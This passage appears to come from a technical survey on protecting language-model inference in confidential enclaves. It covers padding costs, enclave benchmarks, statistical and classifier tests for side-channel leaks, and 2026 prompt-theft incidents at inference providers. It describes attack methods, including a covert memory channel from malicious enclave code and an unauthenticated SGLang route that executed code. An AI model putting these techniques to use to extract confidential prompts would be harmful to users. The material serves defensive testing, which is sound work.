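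Pacer (2019) applied scheduled release to cloud servers and let the schedule vary with public information. A video site could use one schedule for each picture resolution, since the resolution doesn't identify the video. In a test with four videos, a classifier that had identified the video more than 99% of the time without Pacer did no better than guessing with it. Viewers saw no interruptions, although the padding averaged four times the size of the video data.

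Results were worse on a medical website, where padding added 142.8% to the data on average. With a schedule based on the 99th percentile of response times, the server's peak throughput fell by 14.4% and responses took 10–18 times as long. With one based on the 80th percentile, responses took 3–5 times as long, but throughput fell by about 30% because requests that missed the schedule timed out. An operator choosing a deadline for a language model must also balance response time against throughput lost to timeouts.

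Mehta and colleagues put Pacer's scheduling program in the hypervisor, which they trust. A confidential service has to run it inside the enclave because the hypervisor belongs to the host. Pacer also uses dummies to hide delays from outsiders, but the researchers note that a legitimate recipient can always tell a dummy from real data. When the two parties to an evaluation distrust each other, the recipient is a possible attacker, so the h(p) limit still applies.

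### The price of the enclave itself

Recent benchmarks of confidential GPU mode show how these costs compare with the price of the enclave.

| GPU and test | Throughput lost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| H100, Llama 2 7B | 4–8% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| H100, Mistral 7B | 15.0% | Wang and colleagues |
| H100, Qwen3 30B | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| Eight B200s, 2,048-token answers | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
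| Eight B200s, 256-token answers | 14.4% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200, standard software | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |

Wang and colleagues at Mozilla's Anonym report throughput losses of 17.7% and 21.1%, calculated as a share of the lower, confidential throughput. As a share of normal throughput, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%. Users also waited 21.8% and 27.8% longer for the first token. These increases are a poor guide to delays in a normal service, because the test sent requests several times faster than the server could answer them, and most of the wait was queueing.

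The two H100 studies used different models, software and clouds, and Wang and colleagues did not trace the source of the slowdown, but Asad and Grunseid did on Blackwell. Every command from the CPU to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In one test, vLLM sent about 185 commands per step, which added 2.3 milliseconds. Software that bundles the commands avoids most of this delay. When a model runs on several GPUs, most of the remaining slowdown comes from encrypting the data they exchange during prefill, so it affects short answers most. Chrapek and colleagues likewise found that the slowdown on the H100 shrank as batches and prompts grew.

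If the 3-minute evaluation is the baseline without an enclave, the costs compare as follows:

| Change | Added machine time |
|---|---|
| Enclave that loses 3% of throughput | 6 seconds |
| Enclave that loses 17.5% | 38 seconds |
| Enclave that loses 39% | 115 seconds |
| Running in step to 1,024 tokens | 434 seconds |

Hiding the answer lengths from the host therefore adds nearly four times as much overhead as even a badly configured enclave. Most of that overhead comes from the gap between the cap and the average answer length. If the parties can accept a cap of 512 tokens, the run in step takes about 5 minutes instead of 10.

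## Testing whether a leak is closed

Hiding answer lengths can more than triple machine time, so an operator needs to know that the defence works. The tester runs the service on two different sets of secrets, records everything an observer could record, and looks for any difference between the recordings. Each observer needs a separate test. A test against an eavesdropper only has to record network traffic, but a test against the host also has to record memory accesses and the traffic between the CPU and GPU.

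The two sets should be as different as possible. To test length padding, one set could contain questions that the model refuses in a sentence, and the other could contain questions whose answers reach the length cap. The tester should mix runs from both sets in random order, because otherwise a machine that warms up during the day could create a difference unrelated to the secret. The tester should also turn off prefix caching, unless that is what is being tested, because it lets the server answer a repeated question sooner.

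### The fixed-versus-random test

*A testing methodology for side-channel resistance validation* (Goodwill, Jun and colleagues, 2015) describes a standard way to compare such recordings when testing cryptographic hardware. In the fixed-versus-random version, one set of recordings comes from a single input repeated many times and the other from random inputs. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) applies the same test to the Edge TPU, a small chip for running machine-learning models.

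The test uses Welch's t-statistic,

t = (m₀ − m₁) / √(s₀²/n₀ + s₁²/n₁),

where m is the average of a measurement in each set, s its standard deviation and n the number of recordings. Testers usually count a t above 4.5 or below −4.5 as a leak. According to *POLARIS* (2025), chance alone would produce such a value less than once in 100,000 tests if the sets are large.

Suppose an enclave holds every reply until a deadline. Replies to one fixed question leave 12.8 milliseconds after the deadline on average, and replies to random questions 12.0 milliseconds after it. Both have a standard deviation of 5 milliseconds. With 1,000 recordings in each set,

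t = 0.8 / √(25/1,000 + 25/1,000) ≈ 3.6.

The service passes, but only because the test was too small:

| Recordings in each set | t, if the averages stay the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 | No leak found |
| 1,000 | 3.6 | No leak found |
| 4,000 | 7.2 | Leak found |

A pass therefore means little unless we know how small a leak the test could have found. Kario (2025), who tests the encryption library OpenSSL, also requires the 95% confidence interval for the average difference to be narrower than one clock cycle. With 5 milliseconds of noise and a 3 GHz processor, that would take about 7 × 10¹⁵ recordings per set. The operator of a language model has to accept a wider interval, such as 0.1 milliseconds, which takes about 77,000 recordings per set.

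The t-test also compares only averages. If a server sends 50-byte messages for one secret and an equal mix of 40- and 60-byte messages for another, the averages match and t stays near zero, but an observer could tell the secrets apart after one message. A test that compares whole distributions, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test from the cache audits, would find this difference.

Long recordings cause the opposite problem. A memory trace with a million positions needs a million t-tests, and at a threshold of 4.5 about seven would give false alarms. *Rosita++* (2021) calls the threshold inadequate for that many points. Jun and Rohatgi (2013) fail a device only if t passes the threshold at the same position in two independent sets of recordings, which would rarely happen by chance.

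### Training an attacker on the recordings

A classifier can find patterns spread over many signals, which t-tests on individual signals would miss. The tester trains it on part of the recordings and measures its accuracy on the rest. The training recordings must come from the defended service, not an undefended copy.

If the two secrets are equally likely, guessing is right half the time. The classifier's normalised advantage is

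(accuracy − 0.5) / 0.5,

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. The best possible attacker, who knows the exact probability of every observation o under both secrets s and s′, has an advantage of

½ · Σ |P(o | s) − P(o | s′)|.

Suppose, as in the rash example, that a server adds 0 to 15 random bytes to each token. A full stop and "applying" then share eight of their 16 possible record sizes, so the sum gives an advantage of 0.5, or 75% accuracy. A classifier that reaches only 60% has an advantage of 0.2 and underestimates the leak. Apart from sampling error, a classifier's result is a lower bound on the leak, because no classifier can beat the best possible attacker.

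### SNPeek

*SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source toolkit that carries out both steps, recording and classification, for confidential virtual machines on AMD SEV-SNP. The toolkit runs in a modified hypervisor and, like TDXRay, blocks access to memory pages to list the ones a program uses. It can also record which cache lines the program has used and which 16-byte blocks of encrypted memory have changed. Page tracing increased the running time of one small test program about 1,200-fold, from 0.46 milliseconds to 0.56 seconds, which is acceptable for a test before launch.

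The first case study was a private database lookup, in which the host should not learn which entry a user wants. In Google's Project Oak, ordinary lookups of six keys each left a distinct sequence of pages and cache lines. The team then tested two defences, a constant-time scan that reads the whole table for every lookup and the oblivious RAM that the messaging service Signal uses. The classifiers had to distinguish ten lookups of the first entry from nine such lookups followed by one of the last entry, with 1,500 recordings of each case.

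| Classifier and what it could see | Advantage against the scan | Advantage against oblivious RAM |
|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier, summary counts of all signals | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Neural network, sequence of pages | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Neural network, pages and changes in encrypted blocks | 0.80 | 0.32 |

A tester who stopped after the first two rows would have approved the scan, but the third attacker could tell the two cases apart with 90% accuracy. The leak arises because AMD's memory encryption is deterministic, like Intel's, and the host can read the encrypted bytes. When the oblivious RAM writes back an entry, the encrypted block changes only if the entry's value is non-zero.

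The result depends on the hardware. Intel TDX stops the host from reading encrypted memory, and AMD plans similar protection for its Zen 5 processors. Signal designed its oblivious RAM for Intel's SGX, which does not leak in this way, so Zhang and colleagues do not claim a weakness in Signal's service. But an operator who moves a data-oblivious tokenizer from Intel to AMD hardware should test it again.

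The second case study examined software that counts which entries are common among many users, such as new words typed on phones, and adds random noise to protect individuals. The attacker submits 99 fake entries for one website and watches the program process the victim's entry. If the victim visited a different site, the program runs its final loop one extra time. A simple classifier detected the extra pass every time.

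The researchers added a random number of dummy entries to hide the extra pass, about 200 on average at one setting. By their formula, that much noise should limit an attacker who sees only the number of passes to about 52.6% accuracy. The defence worked in the final loop, but a classifier that counted visits to individual pages in an earlier stage exceeded the limit, which had been calculated on the assumption that the attacker could not see those counts. In a harder test with 301 websites of interest, an attacker with well-chosen fake entries always detected whether the victim had visited one of the sites, and identified which one with a normalised advantage of 0.44.

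In the third case study, the code inside the enclave was malicious. It signalled each byte of a secret by writing to one of 256 blocks in a memory page, and the host watched which block changed. This transferred 497,000 bits per second without errors. At that rate, the 500 secret questions of 119 tokens each from the earlier example would leak in about 2 seconds, and a 4 GB model in about 18 hours. The parties to an evaluation should therefore inspect any code that one of them supplies, such as a scoring program. Testing alone could miss a program that starts signalling only on a particular input.

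None of the case studies measured a language model, although the team's slides (Moghimi, Zhang and colleagues) list model inference as a use of confidential machines. TDXRay is the closest equivalent for language models on Intel hardware.

### Why a failed attack is weak evidence

The database test shows two ways a failed attack can mislead. The simple classifier's data included the number of changed blocks but not their exact sequence, so it missed what a stronger model found. The neural network given only pages could not have found the leak, however good it was.

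The classifiers in *Whisper Leak* kept improving as the training set grew, and *NetEcho* later recovered topics and text from services that already grouped their tokens. An operator's test covers today's methods, but a host can keep its recordings and analyse them years later with better methods.

A small leak can go undetected if the test set is small. If the database study held back a fifth of its recordings, as the toolkit normally does, it tested each classifier on 600. A measured accuracy of 50% on that test set is compatible with a true accuracy of about 54%. An observer who is right 54% of the time on a single run would be right about 96% of the time by taking a majority vote over 500 independent runs with the same secret.

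Goodwill and colleagues, who designed their test for certification, accept that no standard programme can guarantee resistance to every attack. *Mitigating Power Attacks through Fine-Grained Instruction Reordering* (2021) likewise notes that failing the t-test proves that a leak exists, but passing it shows only that a certain number of measurements did not reveal one. Testing is still the best way to find out that a defence such as random padding is too weak.

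### Testing a defence that does not depend on the secret

If an enclave sends one 4,096-byte message at noon whatever happens, no classifier can learn anything from the message's size or timing. The test only has to check whether the program follows this rule.

For message sizes this needs no statistics. Every message must have exactly 4,096 bytes, and a single exception is a fault. Ordinary questions are a poor way to find exceptions, because 1,000 correct messages in a row are still compatible with a fault in one message out of 333. It is better to choose inputs likely to break the rule:

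- an empty answer, and one that reaches the cap
- text full of line breaks or Chinese characters, which JSON can lengthen
- a request that the server rejects or the user cancels
- a run that misses its deadline.

Timing still needs a statistical test, because no computer sends a message at exactly the intended moment. The tester can compare the release times of the shortest and longest runs. If the design is also meant to hide the amount of work from the host, both runs should have the same number of GPU steps and the same data transfers.

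An argument that a leak is closed covers only the observables that its author listed. The constant-time scan reads the same addresses for every lookup, so the addresses do not depend on the secret, but on AMD hardware the changes in encrypted memory still depended on it. It is therefore also useful to record a broad range of signals and apply a strong classifier to them, to search for leaks that nobody had thought of.

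### What attestation adds to a test

Attestation lets a user check, by comparing program fingerprints, that the enclave loaded the same padding code that was tested. Without it, the operator could have a padded version tested and then run an unpadded one.

But a program with a leak has a valid fingerprint too, and the test result applies only if the hardware and settings are the same as in the test. In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), Trail of Bits warns that anything the fingerprint leaves out can become a vulnerability. It found several vulnerabilities that broke WhatsApp's privacy promise, and Meta fixed them all. For example, if a service reads its padding size from a settings file that the fingerprint does not cover, the host could set the size to zero without changing the attestation.

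In two incidents in November 2026, enclave protection failed without a side-channel attack. The attackers accessed prompts directly rather than inferring them from sizes, timing or memory addresses, so padding would not have helped.

The first was discovered through planted secrets. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes putting unique links and credentials into about two million prompts and watching for anyone who used them, which revealed breaches at three providers. OpenRouter, the gateway company, says in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it removed three providers, but does not name them. Its statement links to an incident report from Phala, which runs only enclave-based services, and Miller identifies Phala as apparently one of the three.

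According to Miller, the breached Phala server was running in a developer bypass mode, and the attacker also broke into a monitoring dashboard outside the enclave's protection. Miller thinks that the enclave, if used properly, should have stopped the attack. An open-source developer had reported similar problems earlier. *Is private inference real yet?*, a public scorecard of private inference services, fails Phala's models on its rule against backdoors and debug paths. The scorecard checks attestations automatically every day, but a human reviewer has to check compliance with this rule.

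Planted secrets are a useful test for stolen text, but not for side channels. A planted password exposes a leak only when someone uses it, and a host that only estimates the length of an answer never learns the password. The test also misses a thief who copies prompts without using their contents. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that none of the three providers knew of its breach until the researchers told it, although the earliest breach had begun in mid-July.

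At NEAR AI, the fault was in SGLang, the serving program inside the enclave. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) states that an attacker ran code on one server and could have watched requests there on 8 November, including confidential ones. Miller explains that SGLang's route for updating a model's weights can run incoming data as code. The route is meant to have a password, but NEAR AI had not set one, and a second fault, in its own proxy, let an outside request through. Users could not have learned of the fault through attestation, because it correctly identified the program that contained the fault.

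NEAR AI had published its code and settings so that anyone could check them, and volunteers did. Miller reports that reviewers at the app company teemoon noticed the missing password in August and noticed in September that only the proxy protected those routes. They missed the route that could run code and the fault in the proxy, which the attacker used together in November.
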